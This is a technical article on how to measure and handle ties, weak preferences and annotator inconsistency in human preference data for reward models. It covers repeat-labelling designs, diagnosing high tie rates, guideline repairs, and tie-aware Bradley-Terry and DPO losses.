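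The study's published numbers are also inconsistent. By its definitions, 286 of those 392 comparisons differed by more than 15 points, but it reports only 240 such differences across all seven pairs.

The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent provide better evidence. Scores differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of the 281 comparisons and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Equivalence is debatable even in these pairs, because one prompt asks how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app without exploiting it, and its counterpart omits that condition.

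When an annotator scores the same response more than once, researchers don't have to judge whether two different responses are equivalent. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where one person had scored the same model's identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, meaning answers from someone with no real opinion, and 14 as opinions formed on the spot.

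The 57% is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all labels. The researchers assigned these categories by reading the content and apparently didn't require the earlier conversation to match, though a reply to "thank you" might deserve a different score after good advice than after bad advice.

An annotator's scores can also change without changing which responses they prefer, for example if they score everything 15 points lower on a bad day. The study therefore doesn't provide a self-disagreement rate that can be used in the formula for pairwise labels.

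In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour people who make few distinctions between prompts. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

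They also point out that consistency checks miss differences in interpretation. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both are consistent, and their differences count as lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues likewise warn that lasting disagreement can come from different readings of the task. Clearer instructions would reduce that kind of disagreement, but not disagreement caused by a real difference in values.

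### How many repeats and tie-enabled labels to budget for

Diagnosing individual pairs takes too many labels for most collectors. In the main simulation by Saravanan and colleagues, each pair had 512 forced-choice labels, between 2 and 64 repeats, and the same number of labels with a tie option. The goal was to sort pairs by whether lasting disagreement or indifference exceeded 0.15. Identifying all three types of pair required both repeats and labels with a tie option.

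Even with 64 repeats, the estimate of one pair's lasting disagreement has a standard error of about 0.12, so about one in seven pairs with a true value of 0.02 would appear to exceed 0.15. The paper's formulas for a guaranteed result require far more data. If a pair's true values are 0.1 away from the cut-offs, sorting it correctly with 95% confidence takes about 15,300 repeats, 61,300 forced choices and 960 labels with a tie option. These are worst-case figures, but they show why diagnosing every pair is impractical.

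Averages over many pairs are much cheaper. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, and the following design is a reasonable size:

1. Draw 200 pairs at random from the main collection, and have two annotators judge each one independently. They should choose a response and then grade the difference, with "negligibly better / unsure" as the lowest grade.
2. Have the same two people judge each pair again several days later, mixed in with other work. Hide their earlier answers and draw a new random order for every showing.
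3. Use the share of "negligibly better / unsure" answers as the estimate of indifference. It is not interchangeable with the tie rate from a format with a tie button.
4. Ignore the grades and look only at which response each person picked. Count the pairs where both annotators repeated their own choice but chose opposite responses, and the pairs where both contradicted themselves.
5. Double the first count, subtract the second and divide by 200. This gives the average lasting disagreement, and is the same formula as before in a form that is easier to calculate by hand.

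For example, if the two annotators consistently chose opposite responses in 29 pairs and both changed their choice in 18, the estimate is (2 × 29 - 18)/200 = 0.20.

The whole exercise takes 800 labels, less than 3% of a budget of 30,000. If annotators disagree with themselves 30% of the time and with each other 40% of the time, the margin of error on lasting disagreement is about 0.11. Halving that margin takes four times as many pairs. If about 30% of answers are "negligibly better / unsure", the margin on that share is between 3 and 6 percentage points, depending on how similar the four labels on each pair are.

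An average of 0.20 could mean that every pair has some lasting disagreement or that a fifth of the pairs divide people completely. Splitting the sample by prompt type can help, because disagreements about creative writing may be more lasting than those about facts. But 50 pairs of one type give a margin of error of about 0.22, so anyone comparing two types should plan for at least 200 pairs of each.

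## Finding the cause of a high tie rate

When annotators answer "tie" a third of the time, the cause may be bad guidelines, near-identical responses, easy prompts or bored annotators. If nobody has told annotators whether a thorough answer beats a brief one, some of them will call the pair a tie. Better guidelines can prevent those ties, but not ties between responses that give the same advice. To find the cause, the collector has to look at which pairs tie, who calls them ties, and how the same people label pairs with a known answer.

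### Tie rates in published data

There is no normal tie rate to compare with, partly because researchers count different things. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, counted ties in a set of Chatbot Arena conversations and in UltraFeedback, where a tie means that GPT-4 gave two responses the same score. *BayesJudge* (2026) similarly derived ties from people's ratings of summaries in the SummEval dataset. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had students compare two responses and let them answer "None".

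| Data | What counts as a tie | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena conversations (Guo and colleagues) | A vote for neither response | 29.4% |
| Three Chatbot Arena datasets (Tang and colleagues) | A draw | 30–40% |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023–24 (Chen and colleagues) | The "tie" button only | 18.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, often-compared models (*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*) | Median across pairs of models | 11.4% |
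| UltraFeedback (Guo and colleagues) | Equal GPT-4 scores | 17.0% |
| SummEval (*BayesJudge*) | Equal ratings from one person | 14.7% |
| Student comparisons (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | "None" | 20% |
| Chinese paintings (Zhao and colleagues) | One expert's tie answers | 0–25.7% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | Several people's labels average zero | 22% |

Reported tie rates for Chatbot Arena alone range from 11.4% to 40%. Of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, about 19% were "tie" and another 17% were "both are bad". Together these make up about 36%, which suggests that the draws in Tang and colleagues' data include both. Two analysts could therefore report tie rates of 19% and 36% from the same votes.

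SummEval's raters had no tie option, so its ties are cases where they gave equal ratings. Experts tied 15.9% of the time and crowdworkers 13.9%, from which *BayesJudge* mistakenly concludes that both groups interpret the tie option similarly. UltraFeedback's ties come from GPT-4's scores, not from human raters. In one example, GPT-4 gave 8.5 to two responses that both say Ninette de Valois was a dancer, choreographer and founder in the world of ballet. A version of the dataset widely used for training still lists one of them as preferred.

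These figures don't support blaming a high tie rate on bad guidelines. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, and their annotators answered "None" 20% of the time. HelpSteer2-Preference had long, specific guidelines and no tie option, yet the labels on 22% of its pairs averaged zero. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but evidently a study can give vague instructions without getting a very high tie rate, and some pairs will still be close when the guidelines are detailed.

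### What each cause predicts

Most possible causes of a high tie rate leave different traces in the data. To see them, the collector needs to have at least two annotators label each pair in a sample, and to record who gave each label.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are alike | Annotators agree on which pairs tie | Read the tied pairs side by side |
| The guidelines don't cover a trade-off | On the same pair, some say "tie" and others choose firmly | See whether their reasons name different criteria |
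| The prompts are easy | Ties cluster by prompt, and both responses are good | Collect new responses to the same prompts from other models |
| Annotators can't verify the content | Ties cluster by subject | Give the tied pairs to an expert |
| Annotators hedge or make little effort | Ties cluster by annotator, even on pairs with a clear winner | Compare annotators on the same pairs |
| Annotators' standards have risen, and "tie" also covers two bad responses | Ties increase over time on unchanged pairs | Have new people label an old batch |

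For example, nearly everyone should call the "trim" and "cut" basil responses a tie. On the pair with salad leaves and ice cubes, one annotator might say "tie" because both methods work, while another firmly chooses the salad leaves because the user asked about fresh basil. If annotators call the glass of water and the fridge a tie, someone who knows about basil should be able to choose between them.

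A high tie rate can have several causes at once, and some of their patterns overlap. An easy prompt often leads to similar responses, so its ties will fit both the first and third rows. The remedy depends on which cause matters more. If other models' responses to the same prompt don't tie, changing how the responses are sampled will help. If they still tie, the collector needs different prompts.

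### How much easy prompts explain

Tang and colleagues found that draws were 1.37 times as likely on very easy prompts and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones, but prompts with intermediate ratings on either scale were not clearly different from the rest. The most subjective prompts produced fewer draws than average.

A risk ratio of 1.37 is too small to account for most ties. Suppose a third of a collector's prompts are very easy and annotators tie on 30% of the others. They would then tie on about 41% of the very easy ones, for an overall rate of 34%. Deleting every very easy prompt would lower the tie rate by only four percentage points.

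The effect on true ties could be larger than the published figure. If the draws include "both are bad" votes, some come from prompts that were too hard for both models. Those draws would partly hide the link between easy prompts and ties between good responses.

The same study gives a reason not to treat ties as evidence that two models are equally good. Rating systems like those used in chess move two players' ratings closer together after a draw. When the researchers left out these updates, the ratings predicted votes 0.5% to 3% better in relative terms, depending on the system. Leaving out the same number of random votes made almost no difference. If a new model often ties with an older one, the reason may be that both can answer the prompts.

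### Differences between vendors and annotators

The effect of annotators is hard to separate from the effect of prompts when different people label different data, as in HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI supplied annotators for its general, science and code subsets, where the combined labels cluster around "better" for one response or the other. Another vendor, Translated, supplied annotators for the multilingual subset, where the labels peak near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements. Alternatively, they suggest, the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023.

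Neither explanation fits all the data. The code prompts came from ShareGPT too, but their labels cluster around "better". Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, and those labels peak at zero. The same vendor therefore produced both patterns on prompts from the same source. The two datasets also differ in their guidelines, subject matter and responses, any of which could explain the difference in labels. Giving both vendors the same few hundred pairs would have shown whether their annotators judge differently.

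The painting study by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to that test, because all the experts in a category judged the same pairs with the same rubric. Tie rates still ranged from 0% to 25.7% across the 15 experts. Each expert made about 3,060 judgements, so chance can't explain the range, though differences between the three categories may explain part of it. Better wording is unlikely to remove differences this large between people who already share a rubric.

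Experts who gave more ties also agreed less with the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. That may be right, but the correlation could also arise without any hedging, because the comparison was between whole rankings, and a ranking built from fewer decisive choices is noisier. An expert who accurately reported every tie could therefore end up further from the consensus than a colleague who guessed. A better test for hedging is to see who answered "tie" on pairs where the other four experts all chose the same winner.

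People can also change how they use the options over time. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters on Chatbot Arena for at least a month each. Their "both are bad" votes on unchanged models rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. People who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Ties didn't increase, but in a format where "tie" also covers two bad responses, the same change in standards would have raised the tie rate.

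Chen and colleagues removed most of this drift by measuring it on other pairs of unchanged models, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A collector can similarly include a fixed set of old pairs in every month's work and show them to annotators who haven't seen them before. If ties increase on the old pairs too, the new responses aren't the reason.

### Pairs, people or task format?

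Dsouza and Kovatchev studied whether disagreement comes mainly from the data, the annotators or the task. They took 720 prompts, each with two responses, from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Thirty-three graduate students rated each response on its own from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better one of each pair and said how much better it was. The same two people judged each item in both formats. An item counted as ambiguous if their labels were at least three points apart.

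The two formats mostly produced different ambiguous items. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets, and the amount of disagreement on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with the amount in the other. When the researchers used pairs of language models as annotators, the overlap with the items that people found ambiguous was below 0.07. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone, and that difficulty depends more on the experiment's design than on the items.

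That conclusion is too strong, because nobody repeated the task in the same format. Two labels give a very noisy measure of how ambiguous an item is. Suppose 40% of items are hard, and two people strongly disagree on a hard item a quarter of the time, whatever the format. In each round, 10% of items would look ambiguous, close to the 9.8% and 13% in the study. Only a quarter of those would look ambiguous again in the other round, which matches the observed overlap of 0.25, even though the format has no effect and all the ambiguity comes from the items.

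The published figures also show that annotators partly agreed on which pairs were ties. Out of every 100 pairs, the two annotators gave the same answer on 59, and on another 22 one named a winner and the other answered "None". Since "None" made up 20% of all answers, or 40 of the 200, both must have chosen it on about 9 pairs. When one annotator answered "None", the other therefore did too about 45% of the time (2 × 9 / 40), compared with 20% if each had assigned the same number of ties at random. Some ties clearly depended on the pair, but in the remaining 55% of cases the other annotator named a winner, which could be due to vague instructions, different tastes or hedging.

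### Estimating how many pairs are indistinguishable

To estimate how many ordinary pairs annotators can't tell apart, a collector can mix in pairs with known answers. Some should come from an identical-pair check. The others should contain a planted difference, which an editor makes by adding a flaw to a good response, such as changing "It will keep for about a week" to "It will keep for about a month".

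Suppose annotators answer "tie" on 60% of the identical pairs, 10% of the pairs with a planted difference and 34% of the ordinary pairs. If every ordinary pair behaves like one of the two known kinds, and s is the share that behave like identical pairs, then:

0.60 × s + 0.10 × (1 - s) = 0.34

s = (0.34 - 0.10) / (0.60 - 0.10) = 0.48

So 48% of the ordinary pairs behave as if they were indistinguishable, and these pairs account for 85% of the ties (0.48 × 0.60 = 0.288, out of 0.34). Annotators name a winner in the other 40% of judgements of these pairs, so about 19% of all the ordinary labels are preferences between responses that the annotators couldn't tell apart. Annotators are therefore using the tie option too little, even though the tie rate of 34% looks high.

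The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **There are only two kinds of pair.** In reality, quality gaps vary continuously, and a pair with a small gap might tie 35% of the time. The 48% is best read as a summary of how the pairs behave on average.
- **Annotators treat indistinguishable ordinary pairs like identical ones.** They may be more willing to call exact copies a tie than a near-identical pair with a few different words. If the true rate for such ordinary pairs is 45% instead of 60%, the estimate rises to 69%.
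- **The planted differences are as noticeable as real ones.** If they are too obvious, and annotators tie on 20% of ordinary pairs with a visible difference, the estimate falls to 35%.
- **The same people judge all the pairs under the same instructions, without recognising the checks.** Otherwise the three tie rates describe different behaviour.

With 1,000 ordinary judgements and 200 of each known kind, sampling error adds a margin of about 10 percentage points to the estimate. The assumptions behind the estimate matter more than sampling error. Using trivial rewordings as well as exact copies, and planting flaws of several sizes, would show how much the estimate depends on them.

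Someone also has to check the planted differences. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI judges, counts a tie as correct if the two answers are equivalent, but as "resolution loss" if people agree that one is better. Two graduate students checked 100 pairs from one group in which the researchers had designed one answer to be better. The students agreed on every pair, but they chose the intended answer on only 91. If 9% of a collector's planted differences fail in the same way, and annotators mark 10% of those pairs as ties, almost all of the ties could be correct.

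An expert should read about 50 of the tied pairs and sort them by cause before anyone rewrites the guidelines, because the 48% tie rate alone doesn't identify the cause.

### Why close pairs hide careless annotators

Comparing annotators' labels with an expert's is a poor way to find annotators who make little effort when the pairs are close. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless judgement as a coin toss and a careful one as choosing response A with probability p, the share of the population that prefers it. When p is 50%, a careful annotator's labels are therefore indistinguishable from a careless one's.

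The same model gives the chance that a careful annotator agrees with an expert, where q is the probability that the expert chooses A:

agreement = 0.5 + 2 × (p - 0.5) × (q - 0.5)

An annotator who tosses a coin every time agrees with the expert 50% of the time, whatever p and q are. The table assumes that the expert and the careful annotator are equally likely to choose A. The last column is the approximate number of labels the expert must check to tell the careful annotator from the coin-tosser, with a 5% chance of each kind of mistake.

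| Chance that each chooses A | Careful annotator agrees with expert | Labels to check |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 6,800 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 170 |
| 90% | 82% | 20 |

Most careless annotators choose at random only some of the time, which makes them harder to detect than annotators who always do. Liu and colleagues estimated how many labels it would take to distinguish someone who always pays attention from someone who does so on, for instance, 80% of pairs. For three datasets with many close pairs, it would take 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even if the checker knew the true value of p for every pair. It would take far fewer for a fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner. If each annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, having experts check several hundred of them would cost so much that the company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

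Liu and colleagues propose comparing each annotator's labels with the same annotator's repeat labels, which avoids penalising people for unusual but stable tastes. However, their model assumes that attentive people rarely change their answers, even on close pairs, whereas people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often failed to repeat their "slightly better" choices. Someone who always picks the longer response without reading either would also pass the test.

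Pairs with a planted flaw in one response are a better check of effort. If a careful annotator finds the flaw 90% of the time, about a dozen pairs are enough to detect someone who guesses at random on all of them. Detecting someone who guesses on only a fifth of them takes about 200. Annotators who often answer "tie" on these pairs may be hedging or may lack the knowledge to spot the flaw, so the collector should ask them about a few of the pairs before removing anyone.

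### Repairing the guidelines

If different annotators resolve the same trade-off in different ways, the guidelines need improvement. HelpSteer2-Preference's guidelines, for example, rank the criteria, with instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. An annotator comparing a correct but plain answer with an attractive but false one therefore knows which to choose. The guidelines also tell annotators to search the internet when they are unsure about correctness, which should help reduce ties caused by unverifiable content.

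Ranking the criteria doesn't settle every trade-off. The salad leaves answer and the ice cubes answer both follow the instruction and are correct, so the order of the criteria doesn't decide between them. The developer would need another rule, such as "if the user's purpose is unclear, prefer the answer to the most literal reading of the question".

The guidelines also define the strengths. "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of taste, and annotators shouldn't use it if the responses differ in correctness or in how well they follow instructions. If only one response is correct, the right label is "much better", so the glass of water should be rated much better than the fridge. Without such definitions, a cautious annotator may choose "slightly better" where a confident one chooses "much better", even though both see the same difference.

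Examples can undermine these definitions. "Better" is supposed to mean that one response is clearly better, but the guidelines illustrate it with two similar paragraphs on renewable energy. The accompanying explanation is only that one "could consider" the first response better because it has extra information. An annotator who learned from that example might use "better" for differences that are slight under the written definition.

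The revised guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference contradict themselves about ties. One passage tells annotators to slightly prefer the shorter response when the two are tied. Another allows a preference based on length when the responses are tied on the more important criteria, but doesn't specify which length to prefer. Two annotators could therefore both follow the guidelines and choose opposite responses.

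### Why "prefer the shorter answer" can mislead

The shorter-answer rule, which HelpSteer2-Preference also used, can raise agreement a lot without adding information about quality. Suppose that, without the rule, annotators see no difference on 40% of pairs but have to choose, so they guess and agree 50% of the time. On the other 60%, they agree 80% of the time. Overall agreement is 68%, which gives a kappa of 0.36 if annotators choose the first and second responses equally often.

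Now the collector adds the rule, and every annotator follows it. Agreement on the indistinguishable pairs rises to 100%, overall agreement to 88% and kappa to 0.76. They haven't noticed anything new about the responses, and a program that counts words could have produced the same labels for those pairs.

The rule also changes what a reward model learns. Annotators who guess at random choose the shorter response about half the time, while those who follow the rule always choose it. This is fine if the developer wants brevity to decide between otherwise equal responses. If the rule exists only to get rid of ties, the reward model will learn an unintended preference for brevity.

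The annotators didn't apply the rule uniformly. If all of them had considered a pair tied and followed the rule, they would all have chosen the shorter response. But on the pairs that averaged zero, some slightly preferred one response and others slightly preferred the other, so either someone saw a difference that others didn't, or someone ignored the rule. In 7.6% of samples, annotators didn't state in their written justification which response was better, and in some of these they called the two responses equal. A collector using forced choice can search the written justifications for such remarks and check how often the shorter response wins among the "slightly better" labels.

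### Testing whether a repair worked

Many teams test their guidelines on a small batch before the main collection. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes using about 50 pilot samples to find ambiguities and missing rules. Five annotators then labelled each item, and all five gave different labels on only about 1% of items. The study takes this as evidence that unclear guidelines didn't cause the remaining disagreement. But five people choosing at random among five equally common labels would all pick different labels only 3.8% of the time. Unclear guidelines are also more likely to split people between two readings than to scatter them across five labels.

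Having new people use the guidelines is a better test. *LazyReview* (2025), a dataset of weak arguments in reviews of research papers, used three successive versions of its guidelines, and the last added worked examples. Agreement beyond chance rose from 0.31 to 0.38 and then to 0.52. Among annotators who hadn't helped to develop the guidelines, it rose almost as much, from 0.32 to 0.36 and then to 0.48. Some of that gain could still come from practice if they worked through the versions in order. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are more accurate, as the shorter-answer rule shows.

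To test for accuracy, the collector should relabel pairs that tied under the old guidelines and compare the results with expert judgement. The experts should work independently, be free to call a pair equal, and not know the new rule. Some annotators must relabel the same pairs under the old guidelines, because many ties will disappear even if the guidelines don't change. In the example with a tie rate of 34%, when one annotator has called a pair a tie, a second would agree only 52% of the time.

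Suppose there are 200 formerly tied pairs, and experts find a winner in 80 and call 120 equal. Three groups of annotators each relabel all 200, with one label per pair. On the 80 pairs with a winner, the results might be:

| Guidelines | Expert's choice | Tie | Other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old guidelines | 35 | 30 | 15 |
| New rule about the trade-off | 55 | 10 | 15 |
| "Prefer the shorter answer" | 50 | 0 | 30 |

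The new rule about the trade-off improves the labels, because annotators choose the experts' preferred response in 20 more pairs without making more mistakes. The shorter-answer rule removes every tie but turns half of them into errors, because length is unrelated to quality in this example.

It is just as important to check the 120 pairs that the experts called equal. If the new guidelines work, annotators should still call most of these pairs ties, or mark the difference as negligible if the format requires a choice. If the tie rate on them drops sharply, the new guidelines are leading annotators to pick a winner where the experts see no difference.

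## Using ties and weak preferences in training

A trainer can discard close pairs, give them less weight, or use a model that allows ties. Each method needs data that identifies close pairs, such as tie labels, graded preferences or several labels per pair. If the data has only one ungraded forced choice per pair, a trainer can remove pairs of identical responses but has to treat all other pairs alike.

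### Discarding close pairs

Developers commonly discarded close pairs in 2024. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) give two examples in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. For the DPO training of Llama 3, Meta kept only pairs whose chosen response was labelled "better" or "significantly better". The Qwen2 team generated several responses to each prompt and paired the one a reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest, which avoids most close pairs without needing labels for preference strength.

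Llama 3's rule can remove more than half of a dataset. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the averaged label was zero for 22% of pairs and "slightly better" for another 33%, so the rule would have kept 45%. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the model gets no examples of responses that deserve similar scores.

### Weighting by preference strength

A trainer who has grades can keep the weak preferences and build the grades into the loss. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on HelpSteer2-Preference. Both use a number m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

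margin loss = -log( 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(chosen) - r(rejected) - m))) )

scaled loss = -m × log( 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(chosen) - r(rejected)))) )

The margin loss, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, stays high until the chosen response scores more than m above the rejected one, where m is larger for stronger preferences. The scaled loss multiplies the plain loss by m, which has the same effect as including every "much better" pair (m = 3) three times.

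The two losses treat weak preferences very differently. This table shows how strongly one label pulls on the scores:

| Label | Current gap between the scores | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Much better | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Slightly better | 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Much better | 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

When the model scores two responses equally, a "slightly better" label has a third of the influence of a "much better" label under the scaled loss, but about three quarters under the margin loss. If an annotator has to choose between the "trim" and "cut" basil responses and labels one "slightly better" at random, that guess has more influence under the margin loss than under the plain loss.

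Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with each loss and tested it on RewardBench:

| Starting point | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| From a model already trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best from both starting points. The model trained on ratings scored 93.0 before any preference training, and only the scaled loss improved on that. In training from scratch, the scaled loss scored highest on the Chat-Hard questions, where both responses tend to be good (83.5, against 80.3 for the plain loss and 78.5 for the margin loss). The plain loss was better on reasoning, at 97.9 against 96.0.

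A gain of 1.2 points on one benchmark is modest evidence, and it didn't carry over to DPO. Chatbots trained with DPO versions of the plain, margin and scaled losses scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 on AlpacaEval, with a standard error of about 1.7. Replacing DPO with reinforcement learning from the best reward model raised the score to 57.6, so the loss mattered much less than the training method.

The training data also contained no pairs whose labels averaged zero, so the comparison helps in deciding how to weight slight preferences against strong ones, but not in deciding what to do with ties.

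### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

The statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1967. They reasoned that a judge whose perception isn't sharp enough to detect a small difference will declare a tie. The model follows in three steps:

1. The annotator perceives a difference between responses A and B, which equals the true quality gap plus a random error.
2. The annotator picks A if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α in A's favour, picks B if it exceeds α in B's favour, and otherwise answers "tie".
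3. The random error has the same distribution as in the Bradley-Terry model, where the chance that the perceived difference favours A at all is 1 / (1 + exp(-gap)). Requiring it to exceed α just subtracts α from the gap.

This gives:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(gap - α)))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(gap + α))

P(tie) = 1 - P(A preferred) - P(B preferred)

The threshold for calling a tie is sharp, but it applies to the perceived difference, which varies from one judgement to the next. The tie rate therefore falls gradually as the true difference between the responses grows, as Thurstone's theory suggests.

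Researchers usually write the model with a tie parameter θ = exp(α), so that P(A preferred) = exp(gap) / (exp(gap) + θ). When θ = 1, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, which has no ties. When θ = 3, α is about 1.1 and evenly matched responses tie half the time.

A collector who has run an identical-pair check can use the results to estimate θ instead of guessing it. If annotators answer "tie" on a share t of pairs with no real difference, θ is (1 + t)/(1 - t), so a tie rate of 60% gives θ = 4. Pairs that differ only by a trivial rewording are safer for this estimate than exact copies.

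Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970:

P(A preferred) = exp(rA) / ( exp(rA) + exp(rB) + 2ν × exp((rA + rB)/2) )

P(tie) = 2ν × exp((rA + rB)/2) / ( exp(rA) + exp(rB) + 2ν × exp((rA + rB)/2) )

Here rA and rB are the scores, and ν controls how common ties are. Davidson kept Luce's choice axiom, which in this case means that the odds of A beating B depend only on their strengths, exp(rA) and exp(rB), and not on whether annotators can declare a tie. The Rao-Kupper model does not satisfy this axiom. Davidson also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning.

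Suppose the gap is 1 and evenly matched responses tie half the time. The models then predict:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |

Notation differs between papers, so anyone copying these formulas needs to check it. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) writes ν where Chen and colleagues write 2ν, so ν = 1 in Chen and colleagues' paper corresponds to ν = 2 in the other. Chen and colleagues' first Rao-Kupper formula also has a misprint in the denominator, where A's strength appears twice and the second should be B's.

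Neither model fits real votes well with a single tie parameter. Ameli and colleagues fitted both to Chatbot Arena votes and found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. Giving each chatbot its own tie parameters reduced the errors about a hundredfold. In a reward model, the threshold could similarly depend on the prompt, since draws are more common on easy prompts.

Both models also predict the same tie rate for every pair with a gap of 0, so adding a tie option doesn't help distinguish indifference from firm disagreement.

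### How a forced choice changes the learned gap

When annotators have to choose between responses they consider tied, a Bradley-Terry model can learn the wrong difference in reward between the responses. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) derives the size of this bias for annotators who follow the Rao-Kupper model and choose at random when they see a tie.

With a true gap of 1 and θ = 3, as in the table above, A wins 47.5% of judgements outright, B wins 10.9%, and 41.5% are ties. Under forced choice the ties split evenly, so A gets 47.5 + 20.8 = 68.3% of the votes. The Bradley-Terry model converts that share into a gap of log(0.683/0.317) = 0.77, which is 23% too small.

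Dropping the ties causes the opposite error. A then has 47.5 of the remaining 58.5 points, or 81%, and the learned gap is 1.47.

| True gap | Tie rate | Learned gap if ties split evenly | Learned gap if the trainer drops ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.61 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 11% | 2.54 | 3.98 |

These errors change the size of the score differences relative to the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, but not which response scores higher. A developer who tunes that penalty will compensate for much of the bias without knowing it is there.

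The bias also depends on how annotators behave. If they follow Davidson's model, dropping ties gives exactly the right gap, because the odds of winning don't depend on ties. Splitting ties evenly is then worse than in the Rao-Kupper case, and with ν = 1 it halves every gap.

Liu and colleagues' assumption that annotators choose at random when the perceived difference is below their threshold is just as important. If annotators under forced choice instead pick whichever response seems better, however small the difference, the share choosing A is 73%. The original Bradley-Terry model predicts the same share for a gap of 1, so there is no bias. Annotators' actual behaviour is probably somewhere between the two, since Llama 2's reward models predicted their "unsure" choices only slightly better than chance.

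Liu and colleagues propose a correction for datasets without ties, but the published steps appear to apply it with the wrong sign. They subtract the bias from the model's current score gap before calculating the loss. Because the bias is negative when the gap is positive, this makes the gap in the loss larger, and training settles on an even smaller gap between the scores (0.58 instead of 0.77 in the example). Adding the bias for the model's current gap would recover the true value of 1.

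The team reports that the correction raised the test accuracy of a very small model from 53% to 60%. Unless their code differs from the description, removing the bias can't have caused this improvement.

### Adding ties to DPO

Chen and colleagues tested whether tied pairs help or harm DPO. For the translation task, they had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair. The two non-identical translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one labelled the winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English.

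The data on Reddit post summaries included human choices but no ties, so the researchers trained a model on all the pairs with DPO. For each post, they then treated the pair of summaries whose scores from the model were closest as tied.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as if each had a real winner made the trained models do worse on all three tasks. Two other versions of DPO used the Rao-Kupper or the Davidson model in place of the Bradley-Terry model, with the same pairs labelled as ties. Models trained with these versions did about as well as those trained with ordinary DPO without the tied pairs, and stayed closer to the starting model.

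For a pair with a winner, the Rao-Kupper version of the tie-aware loss is the margin loss with the same margin, α, for every pair. For a pair labelled as a tie, the loss pulls the two scores together. With θ = 3, the pull has a strength of 0.67 when the scores are 2 apart. It is zero when the scores are equal, whereas ordinary DPO would push them apart.

Tie labels also explain why the models changed less. In DPO, two responses have equal scores when training has changed their probabilities by the same factor, so training on a tie label pushes the model to keep the starting model's relative preference between them.

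The researchers also checked whether the trained models could recognise ties in new Chinese-English pairs, half of them tied. These are the results for the Rao-Kupper version with the weakest drift penalty they tested:

| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Standard deviation of the gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
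| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Tie-aware DPO, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The model trained only on clear pairs was extremely confident about ties. A gap of 13 corresponds to a probability above 99.999% that one response is better, though the two translations in these pairs had almost the same quality score. This is the main argument against discarding ties, at least for someone who needs meaningful score differences. Discarding ties led to translations and summaries as good as those from the tie-aware loss.

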